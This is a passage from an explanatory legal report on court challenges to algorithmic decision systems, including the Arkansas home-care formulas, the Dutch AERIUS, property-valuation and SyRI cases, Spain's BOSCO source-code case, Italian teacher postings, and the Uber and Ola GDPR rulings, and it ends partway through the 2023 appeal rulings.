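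The lawsuit has therefore held off the cuts for well over a decade without producing a sound formula. It also cannot guarantee that anyone will provide the care. In 2026 lawmakers cut payments to supported-living providers by $21.8 million, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Some argued that earlier pay rises had been meant partly for the budget tool that never came into use. One provider said any further cuts would probably force her to close.

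### How one answer could cost hours of care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, state nurses used their professional judgment to decide how much home care a disabled person received. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people into care groups. Almost half of the people in the programme, ARChoices, then lost services, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022).

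When a formula sorts people into groups, a small difference in an assessment can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program adds up points for four daily tasks. A total of 11 or more gives a person 32 hours of care a week, and a total of 6 to 10 gives 20 hours. Last year a nurse recorded that a woman needed someone to take her weight when she moved from her bed to her wheelchair. That scored 4 points, for a total of 11. This year another nurse records that the helper only steadies her, which scores 3 points. Her condition is the same, but her total is now 10 and she loses 12 hours a week.

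The nurse may have coded the answer wrongly. Alternatively, the nurse may have recorded everything correctly and the software may have miscounted it. Different information would expose each mistake:

| Kind of information | The nurse coded the answer wrongly | The software miscounted a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of use | Does not expose it | Does not expose it |
| Personal inputs | Expose it if she can compare both years' answers | Do not expose it, because the answers are right |
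| Reasons | Expose it if they identify the changed answer | Probably do not, because they repeat the software's result |
| System information | The scoring guide shows which code was right, and the cut-offs show that it mattered | The rules let an expert recalculate the total |
| Outcome data | Unlikely to reveal one nurse's mistake | May reveal it if many people with the same condition lose hours together |

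The Verge reported in 2018 that Arkansas's software also had errors, which affected people with cerebral palsy and diabetes. The president of the software vendor, CenterPoint Human Services, spoke on the record about the cerebral palsy error. The main court rulings concerned the state's notices and rulemaking rather than these errors.

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal court ordered Arkansas to explain each cut in plain terms, with specific references to the state's method and the person's health conditions. Such a notice could have alerted the woman in the example to the changed answer. It would have been less useful for catching a software error, because the officials writing it would probably have trusted the software.

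### A formula adopted without proper notice

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which provides free lawyers to people with low incomes, also challenged the algorithm in state court. A state agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before adopting it. The recipients alleged that the public notice had left out the algorithm, according to Midpage's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). This challenge did not require proof that the algorithm had miscalculated anyone's hours.

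The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order blocking the cuts in November 2017. The recipients said that the algorithm had reduced their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The court accepted that they faced irreparable harm and were likely to win. It also held that they could challenge the algorithm as a whole without first finishing appeals of their individual assessments.

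On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state had failed to give adequate public notice and barred it from using the algorithm until it properly adopted the rules. The state responded with an emergency rule, which a legislative committee approved the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state's register, *Arkansas Administrative Rules*, lists a rule on the algorithm dated 18 May. The dispute led to a contempt order against the state, which the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the state appeared to have "circumvented" Griffen's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

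Rulemaking is a useful way to get information about a system because an agency has to publish its plans before anyone loses hours, and everyone can read them without hiring a lawyer or signing a protective order. But a court hearing a claim that an agency violated rulemaking requirements reviews the agency's procedure, not whether the formula works, so an agency that loses can publish the same formula and keep using it. The public description may also be too general to reveal a coding error.

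In January 2019 Arkansas replaced the algorithm with another. Nurses employed by a company called Optum visited people at home and asked a set of questions, and software sorted the answers into tiers. Ginger Elder, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor had each been receiving 30 to 33 hours of care a week. The state reduced Dearmore's and Taylor's hours and ended Elder's care.

Under Medicaid rules, the plaintiffs' timely appeals should have kept their care in place until a hearing. The state cut it anyway, which it later called a mistake, and they went without services for two to three months. The state restored their benefits after they sued or their lawyer contacted it. They alleged that at least 30 people had appealed on time but still lost their care until a lawyer intervened.

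The three sued for damages, among other things, and in December 2022 the Eighth Circuit let their claims proceed, including those against officials personally. Their lawyers celebrated the ruling in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court of Appeals* (2022). The court awarded no money because it had decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for a case. No one had to understand the new algorithm to see that the state had cut off care during an appeal, but getting the care back apparently required a lawyer.

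## Nitrogen permits, property taxes and welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands

People in Idaho had to sue to see the formula that had cut their care budgets. In the Netherlands, the highest general administrative court ruled on 17 May 2017 that the government must publish this kind of information without being asked. The case concerned livestock farms near two peat bogs and a program called AERIUS, which calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected nature. The Dutch Supreme Court extended the idea to property valuations in 2018. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the rules for a fraud-detection system whose risk model the government had refused to reveal.

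### A nitrogen budget for six farms

Nitrogen from manure, traffic and industry harms habitats that depend on nutrient-poor soil. By the government's count, 118 of the 162 Dutch sites protected under EU nature law were receiving too much of it. In July 2015 the government introduced a programme that forecast how far nitrogen deposition would fall over the coming years and allowed new projects to add back part of that expected reduction.

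Applicants calculated their share with AERIUS. A project that added no more than 0.05 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year needed neither a permit nor a notification. Between 0.05 and 1 mole, the applicant usually had to notify the authorities, and above 1 mole, the applicant needed a permit. The authorities relied on a single assessment of the whole programme instead of making a new study of each farm's effects on nearby nature, so anyone who objected to one farm had to challenge the national forecasts.

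The ruling, *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), came from the Raad van State (Council of State), the administrative court, and dealt with six permits from the province of Noord-Brabant. One permit allowed a new farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs, which would add up to 2.99 moles of nitrogen per hectare to one of the bogs. Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a local conservation group that works to keep the bogs wet, challenged the permits. It complained that the software made it too easy for other people to get permits, and that outsiders could hardly see the software's assumptions and calculations.

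### Why the court required publication

The court began with EU nature law, under which an authority may approve a project only if no reasonable doubt remains that the site will be unharmed. It accepted that a six-year programme must rely on assumptions and safety margins. But nobody can judge whether a margin is large enough without knowing what it is and how the government chose it.

The second step was about the position of the two sides in court. Because applicants had to use AERIUS, decisions became partly automated, which made them efficient but hard to check. The programme could be a "black box" to outsiders, who could not find out what a decision rested on, while the government could. The principle at stake is equality of arms, which requires that each side have a fair chance to present its case without a serious disadvantage against the other.

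The court concluded that the government must publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and on its own initiative, in a form accessible to outsiders. They must be able to assess the material, or have someone assess it for them, and dispute it with reasons. The judge also needs the material to review whether the decision was lawful. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) cites two earlier rulings in which the same court applied a similar standard.

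The duty fell on the ministers who had designed the programme, although the province had granted the permits. The government therefore could not give the answer that the Houston school district gave its teachers, that it did not have the material either. The words "on its own initiative" also matter because a person who has never seen a system does not know which documents to request. The wording covers choices, data and assumptions but does not mention source code, which became the issue in later cases from Spain and Italy.

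### What the conservation group could and could not check

The court then checked each of the group's objections against the published material, which often did not answer them.

The most important objection was to the forecast. The programme expected average deposition to fall by 385 moles per hectare, from 1,830 in 2012 to 1,445 in 2030. Its own measures would account for only 75 moles of that fall, and existing policies, such as stricter limits on car exhausts, would account for the rest. The group pointed out that reported ammonia emissions had fallen since 2000 but the measured concentration of ammonia in the air had not. A 2016 report from the government's environmental assessment agency confirmed the mismatch and called for more research into its cause. The province replied that the calculations took the mismatch into account, but the group won the point because neither the programme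 nor its supporting documents showed how.

The group could spot the problem from public measurements, but only the government could show whether it was harmless. An official check of the software might not have settled the matter. RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, concluded that AERIUS worked correctly and found no unexplained differences from its own systems. But RIVM also supplied the deposition maps that the programme used, so its systems and AERIUS could agree and still share a mistaken assumption.

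The 0.05-mole threshold shows more plainly how unequal the parties were. One farm below the threshold makes almost no difference, but thousands of them might. The province said that, according to calculations it had never published, all such projects together would add less than 4 moles in 95% of the areas and no more than 7 in the others. Because the data files were large and complex, officials explained the calculations orally at a meeting in July 2016, attended by the ministry, RIVM and the court's independent expert advisers. The conservation group was not invited, and the slides did not contain the calculations. The court held that neither the group nor the judges could assess the threshold.

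Other gaps were smaller but similar. The programme used an assumed economic growth rate of 2.5% a year as a safety margin against disappointing results, but it did not state the expected rate, so nobody could tell how large the margin was. The province said that AERIUS allowed for farmers moving animals closer to the bogs, but the published fact sheets did not mention this. The government had also counted on a certain percentage of farmers in each province giving up their business. The court could not find those percentages in the report that was supposed to support them.

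The group lost two of its arguments, both on matters where there was public information to argue about. It argued that the 2.5% growth forecast was too low, but offered no evidence, and a published RIVM report described 2.5% as a high estimate. It also cited a finding that 59% of farms in the province had broken the rules on air scrubbers, which remove ammonia from the air leaving a barn. The court thought that new monitoring rules dealt with this.

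The court told the ministers to repair the defects and to make the threshold calculations available. It suspended the case without annulling the permits and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether European law allowed a programme like this. About 200 similar cases were already pending.

In May 2019, after the European court answered its questions, the Council of State ruled that permits could not rely on the programme, because the programme allocated room for new nitrogen based on future benefits that were not yet certain. The group had made that objection from the start, and could have done so without seeing the calculations. The disclosure duty has had more influence in later cases than it had on the outcome of this one.

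### Property values nobody could check

Dutch municipalities regularly value all property in their area under a law known as the WOZ, and the value affects the owner's tax bill. They value many homes with a computer model. On 17 August 2018 the Supreme Court, which has the last word in tax cases, considered a valuation that relied on land prices from such a model. When the owner asked where the prices per square metre had come from, the municipal tax official could at first only refer to the computer.

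Dutch law requires an authority to let people inspect the documents relevant to their case, but the official argued that it cannot show them documents it cannot open itself. The Supreme Court agreed, but held that if a decision rests wholly or partly on an automated process, and the person affected wants to check the choices, data and assumptions, the authority must make sure that she can. This applies even if the information is not yet in any document in the file, which makes the official's argument largely irrelevant. The court cited the AERIUS ruling and gave the same reason, that the parties would otherwise be unequal.

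The two versions of the duty differ in when they apply. The ministers had to publish without being asked, whereas the Supreme Court described an owner who wants to check her valuation. The Court's version is probably sensible for property tax, since few owners want to audit a model over a small difference in tax, but it means that the owner has to suspect a problem first.

The passage leaves open what happens if the authority still cannot explain its figure. R.J. Koopman, one of the advocates general who advise the Supreme Court, gives an answer in his opinion, Parket bij de Hoge Raad's *ECLI:NL:PHR:2023:1012* (2023). He writes that if an authority will not or cannot get beyond "computer says no", the obvious course is for the judge to correct the imbalance through the burden of proof or the weight given to the evidence. Dutch procedural law already lets a judge draw conclusions from a party's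 failure to produce what it should. In Hoge Raad's *ECLI:NL:HR:2018:1319* (2018), decided the same day as the valuation case, the Supreme Court also contemplates that a judge may draw an inference when a tax inspector withholds a relevant document.

Koopman's own case concerned a school building that the tax official valued at €10,189,000 and the owner at €7,858,000. They disagreed about the residual value, the share of its replacement cost that a building still has at the end of its expected life. The official used 25 to 27% for the shell, and the owner's representative argued for zero. Suppose a shell would cost €1 million to replace, is halfway through a 50-year life and loses value evenly. It is worth €630,000 if its residual value is 26% and €500,000 if it is zero.

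The official had taken his percentages from a national valuation guide drawn up under the association of Dutch municipalities. The guide is public, but it does not show where the percentages come from. Koopman looked for an empirical basis and found none. The appeal court had said at the hearing that this was a pity, and then required the owner to prove the percentages wrong.

Koopman thought this was a mistake. In his view, an owner who accepts the guide's figures in general but claims that her building is unusual should have to prove it, but the burden of proof should stay with the official when an owner disputes the figures themselves. He advised the Supreme Court to allow the appeal. He also suggested that if nobody can derive residual values from verifiable data, the law might set them at zero.

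This rule could help someone facing an opaque valuation more than disclosure would. She would not need to understand the model, because the authority would risk losing if it could not defend its figure. The rule also gives authorities a reason to buy or build systems they can explain. However, it does not establish what the building is worth, and a model that an official can defend in court might still be a poor one.

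Access can bring only limited equality. Koopman observes that courts call in experts because laypeople cannot understand the raw data, so handing the data over does not solve everything. He also quotes a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, in a dispute about the origin of garlic bulbs, that a party does not always need all the material underlying an expert report to comment on it effectively. If a party says the report cannot be checked, the judge must decide whether he can still rely on it.

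### How SyRI picked people out

The government's Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) looked for people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud, whereas neither the conservation group nor the property owners were under suspicion. Rechtbank Den Haag's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), the English version of the district court's judgment, describes how the system worked.

Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, would ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a SyRI project. They could supply data from 17 categories, including work, housing, debts, education, pensions and benefits. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data outside these categories. A separate agency combined the files, replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for more improbable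 ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off. The agency then restored the names of the people flagged and sent their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which of them to examine more closely.

The result was a risk report, which stayed in a register for up to two years. The report was not a finding of fraud, and an authority could not penalise anyone based on it alone. But nobody had to tell the person about it. The government announced each project in its official gazette, and people who knew about the register could ask whether they were in it. Many people would therefore never have reached the point of bringing a challenge.

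By the time of the judgment, the government had started five projects under the SyRI legislation, all in what officials regarded as problem neighbourhoods. Parliament had passed the legislation without meaningful debate, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, even though the data protection authority had criticised it harshly.

### Winning without seeing the model

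Several civil rights organisations sued the State, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They challenged the legislation itself and did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Government interference with that right must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society, which means it must meet a pressing social need and strike a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion.

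The judges accepted much of the State's case. They agreed that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and a pressing need, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. They also rejected the claimants' argument that the State had to show in advance that SyRI worked. They left open whether the legal basis was clear enough.

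The State lost on the fair balance, which judges can assess only if they know how serious the intrusion is. The claimants said that SyRI used data mining and self-learning algorithms, while the State described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The judges assumed for the time being that the State was not using self-learning methods, but they could not verify its description because it had not given them the model, the indicators or anything else they could check objectively. In any case, the legislation would have allowed more advanced methods.

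The same gap undermined the State's other assurances. The State said that the inspectorate had validated the model, but the court could not see the validation. People could not defend themselves against a risk report if they did not know how it came about. The claimants feared that SyRI would treat poverty or a migrant background as a sign of fraud. They had no outcome data to prove it, but the judges considered the risk real, given the amount of data and the choice of neighbourhoods. The judges could not tell whether the State had dealt with that risk. The State pointed out that human analysts filtered out mistakes, but this did not help because the analysts' method was also secret.

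The court also found too little independent control over the data. Each public body judged for itself whether its own files were necessary, and no independent party looked at the whole collection before a project began. The court concluded that the legislation was insufficiently transparent and verifiable, and declared the SyRI provisions not binding. The government did not appeal.

In The Hague, the State bore the consequences of the missing information, whereas in Wisconsin the defendant bore them when nobody in court knew how COMPAS used gender. The outcomes differed mainly because Article 8 requires a government to justify interfering with private life, so the missing evidence about safeguards counted against the State, which had withheld it. The claimants only had to show that the information was missing, and the State had more or less admitted that.

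The claimants also asked for the risk models from two projects. The court refused, saying that a separate administrative procedure was available for such requests and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the State to disclose the models to them. It also refused to order the State to destroy all the data it had collected, because the claim was too general and depended on individual circumstances. The court thus invalidated the legislation without ordering disclosure, as the judge in Houston had recommended. The judgment ended the use of SyRI, but it did not correct anyone's record or tell people who had been in the register why they were there.

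The judges did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. That question matters more in the Dutch cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers.

### Would disclosure have helped fraudsters?

The State argued that SyRI's indicators had to stay secret because people would adjust their behaviour if they knew them. This is a serious objection to disclosure, but it applies much less to the other two systems. Farmers are supposed to know how AERIUS will treat their plans, and homeowners cannot do much about the size of their plots.

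An earlier Dutch project shows how people might game the system. In 2005, officials in 65 municipalities compared benefit records with water consumption to check people's living situations. Very low use might suggest that someone does not live at the address she has given, but if she knows this, she can leave a tap running.

Other indicators are harder to exploit. In open court, the State volunteered the example of a person who receives social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. Someone who learned of this check could avoid it by correcting the false claim, which is what the government wants. They could instead make both claims false in the same way, but they would then lose whatever they gained from the inconsistency. The State also described the general structure of the scoring in court, and parliamentary papers had mentioned other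 indicators, such as renting several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles within a short period. Evidently the government did not think that every indicator had to stay secret.

The objection is weakest for evidence about whether the system worked. The legislation already required public bodies to report back on the outcomes of the risk reports. The government could have published how many flagged people turned out to have done nothing wrong, and how this varied between groups, without revealing which indicators to avoid. These figures would also have been more useful than a list of indicators for testing the discrimination claim.

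The Rechtbank Den Haag judges called the secrecy a deliberate choice and made the State bear the consequences, though they did not say that the fear of gaming was unfounded. Their wording does not rule out a secret model, because they objected to the lack of insight "or at least" to the lack of legal safeguards that could make up for it. An independent body that examined the model and the data before each project, without publishing anything, might be such a safeguard. But a person with a risk report against her name would still have to trust that body, since she could not check for herself whether the model had got her case right.

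## Source code as a public document: Spain's energy discount and Italy's teacher postings

The SyRI judges left access to the risk models to a separate procedure for requesting public documents. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, used Spain's equivalent to request the source code of BOSCO, government software that decides who gets a discount on electricity. Source code is the instructions that programmers write for a computer to carry out. Civio won the right to see the code after seven years and an appeal to Spain's Supreme Court.

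A freedom-of-information law lets people request documents that public bodies hold. Spain's 2013 transparency law gives everyone this right, without having to give a reason. Civio could therefore ask for BOSCO's code even though no BOSCO decision had gone against it.

### How BOSCO decides

The discount is normally 35% for vulnerable households and 50% for severely vulnerable ones. *Preguntas frecuentes*, a Q&A page from Spain's ecological transition ministry (MITECO), lists a temporary rate of 42.5% for vulnerable households until the end of 2026. Madrid's city council lists a rate of 57.5% for severely vulnerable households.

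The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) described the procedure in its judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). Most households qualify if their income is below a limit that depends on household size and circumstances such as disability. Some groups qualify at any income, including large families and pensioners who receive only the minimum retirement pension. People apply to an electricity supplier, which enters their details into BOSCO. The program has access to tax and social security records and reports whether the applicant meets the requirements. It gives no reasons, and the supplier must follow the result. An applicant who disagrees can complain to the consumer protection services.

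### Wrong refusals found without the code

Existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018, and many lost the discount. The European free-software organisation FSFE reports in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) that the number of beneficiaries fell from 2.4 million to just under 1.5 million, out of an estimated 4.5 million who qualified. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) had put the number of beneficiaries at 1.1 million, out of 5.5 million who qualified. These figures don't show that BOSCO was making mistakes, because people who never apply also go without the discount. Civio blamed the complicated process and the lack of information about refusals as well as the software.

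Individual cases were better evidence. Several applicants rejected by BOSCO contacted Civio, including a retired widow who, according to FSFE, qualified as a pensioner even if her income was over the limit. Civio also found that BOSCO asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require.

Civio could identify these errors without the code because BOSCO was supposed to apply published rules. Anyone who knew the rules and the widow's circumstances could work out the right answer and compare it with the program's. The Houston teachers had no such answer to compare with their scores. But comparing answers finds only the mistakes that somebody reports, and Civio wanted to know whether there were others.

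### Why the ministry and the lower courts refused

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and any other documents explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal. Civio then complained to Spain's Council of Transparency and Good Governance, which reviews such refusals. The ministry told the Council that a computer program was not a document, that disclosure would endanger security and personal data, and that others could copy the software.

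In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code. It rejected the security argument because the ministry had barely explained it, but it accepted that copyright protected the code. Civio received a description of what the program did and how, and test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant.

Civio sued to obtain the code and lost twice. In December 2021 the first court reasoned that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly, so Civio's allegations of errors had no basis. This does not follow, because a specification describes what the programmers were supposed to build. If a programmer left out a condition, the program could refuse people who qualified even though the specification was correct.

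The first court also said that when BOSCO lacked the data to check an applicant, the applicant could submit documents and was not refused. But under the version of the rules that the Tribunal Supremo later quoted, the supplier must reject the application in that situation and pass on the program's reason.

By then the ministry had a more detailed security argument. An official in charge of the computer systems testified that an attacker could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach tax records or data on disability and gender violence. In 2024 the National Court, which heard the first appeal, accepted his report, including its warning that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) singled out that warning in its summary.

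The government's best argument was that applicants don't need the code, because a person can overturn a refusal by proving that she meets the legal requirements, whether or not the program malfunctioned. This is true of the widow, as it was of the homeowner with a holiday-letting licence. But the argument assumes that people suspect a mistake, and someone who receives an unexplained refusal from a government system may believe it.

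### Why the Supreme Court ordered access

Civio's boldest argument was that the code had no copyright protection. Spanish law excludes legislation and official decisions from copyright, and Civio argued that BOSCO was in effect the regulation translated into a programming language. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in its judgment of 11 September 2025, finding that BOSCO was a tool for checking whether people met the rules and that its code had the same copyright protection as any other program. Civio had conceded this point at the hearing.

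Civio won anyway, because copyright and security do not automatically defeat a request under the transparency law. An authority must show that withholding the document is justified and proportionate, and must consider any greater interest in disclosure. The National Court had not weighed these interests.

The judges thought the public interest was strong. BOSCO controlled access to a benefit for people at risk of energy poverty, it gave no reasons, and no independent authority checked whether such programs worked properly. The reasons for a refusal were in effect in the code, where the ministry had translated the law into conditions. The copyright interest was weak by comparison. Copyright lets creators recover their investment, but the State had built BOSCO because the law required it to, and was not trying to sell it. The ministry could also attach conditions to access, such as a ban on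 sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality.

The Supreme Court could not revisit the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried a security risk. However, the government's own cryptology centre had written that releasing source code makes flaws more serious in any application. If that were enough to justify a refusal, no public body would ever have to release code. The judges added that outside scrutiny can reveal flaws early, and that the code contained no applicants' data.

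This answers the general security objection better than the one specific to BOSCO. The judges did not estimate how likely an attack on BOSCO was. Their example of safe publication, Spain's Covid contact-tracing app, is not a very close comparison, since BOSCO has access to tax and social security records. Confidentiality conditions would reduce the risk, but also the outside scrutiny that the judges hoped would improve security.

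### After the judgment

The judgment gave Civio a right to the code, but it is unclear whether the ministry has complied. Civio's page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, offers the specification, the test cases and the judgment for download, but not the source code. Its absence doesn't settle the question, because a confidentiality condition could prevent Civio from publishing the code. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, August 2026) described a new Civio project, supported by the Digital Freedom Fund, to map which authorities were not complying with the ruling and choose two or three cases for further lawsuits. The project's priorities include algorithms in social security and the public employment services.

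Neither Civio nor Vink reports that anyone found a new error in the code, or that any refused household received the discount because of the judgment. The Supreme Court could not have awarded the discount to anyone, because the case concerned only access to the code. For the widow, a complaint about her own refusal would have been a more direct remedy.

### Teachers posted far from home

After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used software to match teachers with posts across the country, based on their points, their preferences and the vacancies. Some experienced teachers were posted hundreds of kilometres from home, while colleagues with fewer points got places those teachers had wanted.

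A teachers' union asked for the algorithm, but the ministry supplied only a description of how it worked. In March 2017 the regional administrative court for Lazio ordered the ministry to provide the source code (judgment no. 3769). The union relied on a law that gives access to people with a direct interest in a document, a narrower right than Civio's. But the court accepted an argument much like one that Civio later made unsuccessfully in Spain. It treated the software as an administrative act in its own right because the software determined where teachers went. The court also held that copyright did not prevent the union from inspecting and copying the code.

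Experts who examined the code for a union reportedly found it bloated and hard to maintain, but these flaws do not prove that any particular teacher got the wrong post. A teacher's posting also depended on the points and preferences of everyone competing with her, so explaining it required their data as well as the code.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further in April 2019. In judgment no. 2270, it approved the use of algorithms for routine decisions but required that people be able to know the rule an algorithm applies. They must be able to learn who designed it, how it reaches decisions, what it prioritizes and which data it uses, in language a non-programmer can understand. Judges must be able to review all of this, including the data. The Council of State held that the ministry's inability to show how the software had assigned the posts was enough to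 make the procedure unlawful, so the teachers did not have to find the mistake.

In judgment no. 8472 that December, the Council of State again ruled for teachers. It added that companies supplying software for official decisions accept the transparency those decisions require, so they cannot rely on confidentiality. The Houston ruling protected the vendor's secrets, but under the Italian approach, a vendor that wants to keep its secrets has to stay out of this kind of work.

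These rulings invalidated the ministry's method for making the postings, but annulling a posting does not decide where the teacher should go instead. They also came years after the teachers had to move or turn down the job. Labour courts helped some teachers sooner by ordering transfers where a colleague with fewer points had received a place the teacher had asked for. These teachers needed their colleagues' results to make their case, and the code would have added little.

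### The limits of a document request

The Spanish case shows why a freedom-of-information request suits an organisation better than a person who has just lost a benefit. Anyone can make a request, and a successful one can expose a fault that affects thousands of people. But the case took seven years, which is far too long for someone who cannot pay her electricity bill. The Dutch duty to publish such information without being asked would at least avoid the delay of making a request and having it refused.

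In Spain, the law also covers only documents that a body subject to it holds and has produced or acquired in the course of its work. If the ministry never measured how often BOSCO wrongly refused widows, Civio cannot obtain that error rate through a request. These laws mostly cover public bodies, so a request would be little use against a bank or a private landlord.

A transparency request is also a poor way to obtain one's own file. Under the Spanish transparency law, people who are already parties to an administrative procedure must seek access under the rules for that procedure, and privacy limits restrict what anyone can learn about other applicants. A requester may therefore obtain the program that processed the applications without learning what data it used for her own.

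French law has recognised source code as a government document since 2016, though French courts have sometimes blocked access, according to FSFE. In the Netherlands, an FSFE volunteer asked for the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates, and lost in court.

### What source code can and cannot prove

Code is most useful for finding a wrong rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that the income limit is €11,000 and a woman receives the minimum pension of €11,500. The law gives her the discount at any income. If the program checks her income first and stops when it exceeds the limit, it never checks her pension. A programmer reading the code could see the mistake and know that it affects every pensioner in her position, including those who never complained.

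If the program makes the checks in the right order but the social security database lists her under the wrong type of pension, she gets the same refusal, and reading the code won't reveal the error. As with a miscoded answer in Arkansas, she needs her own record to find the mistake.

Civio asked in 2018 for the code then in use. If the ministry has changed the program since, the current code may not explain a refusal from that year. An outsider also needs some assurance that the code she receives is the code the ministry runs. Rerunning old applications and comparing the results would help, but she would need the data.

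The Supreme Court described an algorithm as a chain of preset instructions and source code as its translation into a programming language. This description fits BOSCO but not a trained model, whose behaviour depends largely on numbers called weights that a computer has adjusted to match past examples. A very small model could multiply each of two answers by a weight, add the results and refuse anyone whose total is above 0.5. If an applicant's answers both count as 1, the same code accepts her with weights of 0.2 and 0.1, which total 0.3, and refuses her with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, which total 0.7.

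A request for a trained system therefore has to cover the weights as well as the code. An expert with both, and with the applicant's inputs, could repeat the decision and see what happens when one answer changes. Models can have millions of weights or more, and reading them will seldom reveal whether a model treats one group worse than another. To find that out, the expert would have to run the model on many people's data or examine the decisions it has already made.

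## Uber and Ola drivers: using data access to fight dismissal

Private companies rarely have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so drivers for the ride-hailing apps Uber and Ola Cabs used the GDPR to demand the data and the reasoning behind decisions about their work. Most drove in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam because both apps had Dutch companies. An appeal court ruled largely in their favour in 2023. The rulings did little to get dismissed drivers back to work, but data from access requests later became evidence in a much larger claim.

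### Accused of fraud without the details

The dismissal case involved three drivers from the UK and one from Lisbon. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), Uber's systems had linked one driver to irregular trips, and Uber accused another of using software to manipulate its app. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber messaged each driver that it had deactivated his account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only the message to the third driver described what he had allegedly done.

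The other three therefore knew that Uber had accused them of fraud, but not which trips or actions it meant. Their only notice that Uber used automated decision-making was a general statement in its privacy notice, which said Uber used it to deactivate users it had found to be fraudulent.

The drivers relied on two articles of the GDPR. Article 15 gives people a right to access their personal data and information about the logic behind automated decisions. Article 22 generally forbids decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions if the person has consented or a contract makes them necessary, but it must then let the person contest the result and have a human reconsider it.

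### One undefended judgment and three contested ones

In a separate case brought by five British drivers and one Dutch driver, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on 24 February 2021 against Uber. It annulled Uber's decisions to dismiss the drivers, which it declared solely automated. It gave Uber a week to reactivate their accounts, with a €5,000 fine for each day of delay. Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing* puts the compensation at more than €100,000.

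Uber had not appeared in court. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that Uber said it learned of the case only in April, because the drivers' side had not followed the proper procedure, and that it would ask the court to set the judgment aside. Whatever the outcome of that request, the drivers won by default, without the court hearing Uber's account of how it made the decisions. The case therefore does not show that access to information can win back a job.

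Uber and Ola did defend the three cases that the same court decided in March 2021. In the dismissal case, Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that two employees on its risk team had to agree before it deactivated anyone. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. The drivers had not contested Uber's account, so the court found that the decisions were not solely automated and that Uber did not have to explain its algorithm. The court did order Uber to give two of the drivers the data behind the decisions.

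The second case concerned Uber's data more generally, including how it matched drivers with passengers. The court found that the drivers had not shown a significant effect on them. In the third, the court found that Ola automatically deducted money from a driver's earnings when its system classified a ride as invalid. The court considered this a significant effect, so Ola had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, in enough detail for drivers to check whether the decision was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had previously recognised a right to such information.

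The drivers also obtained some of the personal data used as inputs. Uber had already shown them their average rating over the last 500 trips, and the court ordered it to provide the ratings for individual trips without identifying passengers, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. But the court rejected most of the requests as too vague. It also let Uber blur the start and end points of trips, which protected passengers but made it harder for drivers to check fares.

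### When a human reviewer counts

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three rulings, which are easiest to tell apart by the last digits of their case numbers:

| Ruling | Company | What the drivers wanted explained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793 | Uber | Matching, pricing and ratings | Mostly for the drivers |
| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796 | Uber | Deactivation for alleged fraud | For three of the four drivers |
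| ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804 | Ola | Fraud scores, earnings profiles and ride allocation | Mostly for the drivers |

In the dismissal case, the appeal judges had to decide whether the risk team's work amounted to real human involvement. They drew on guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. These say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that merely approving what the software proposes does not count as human involvement.

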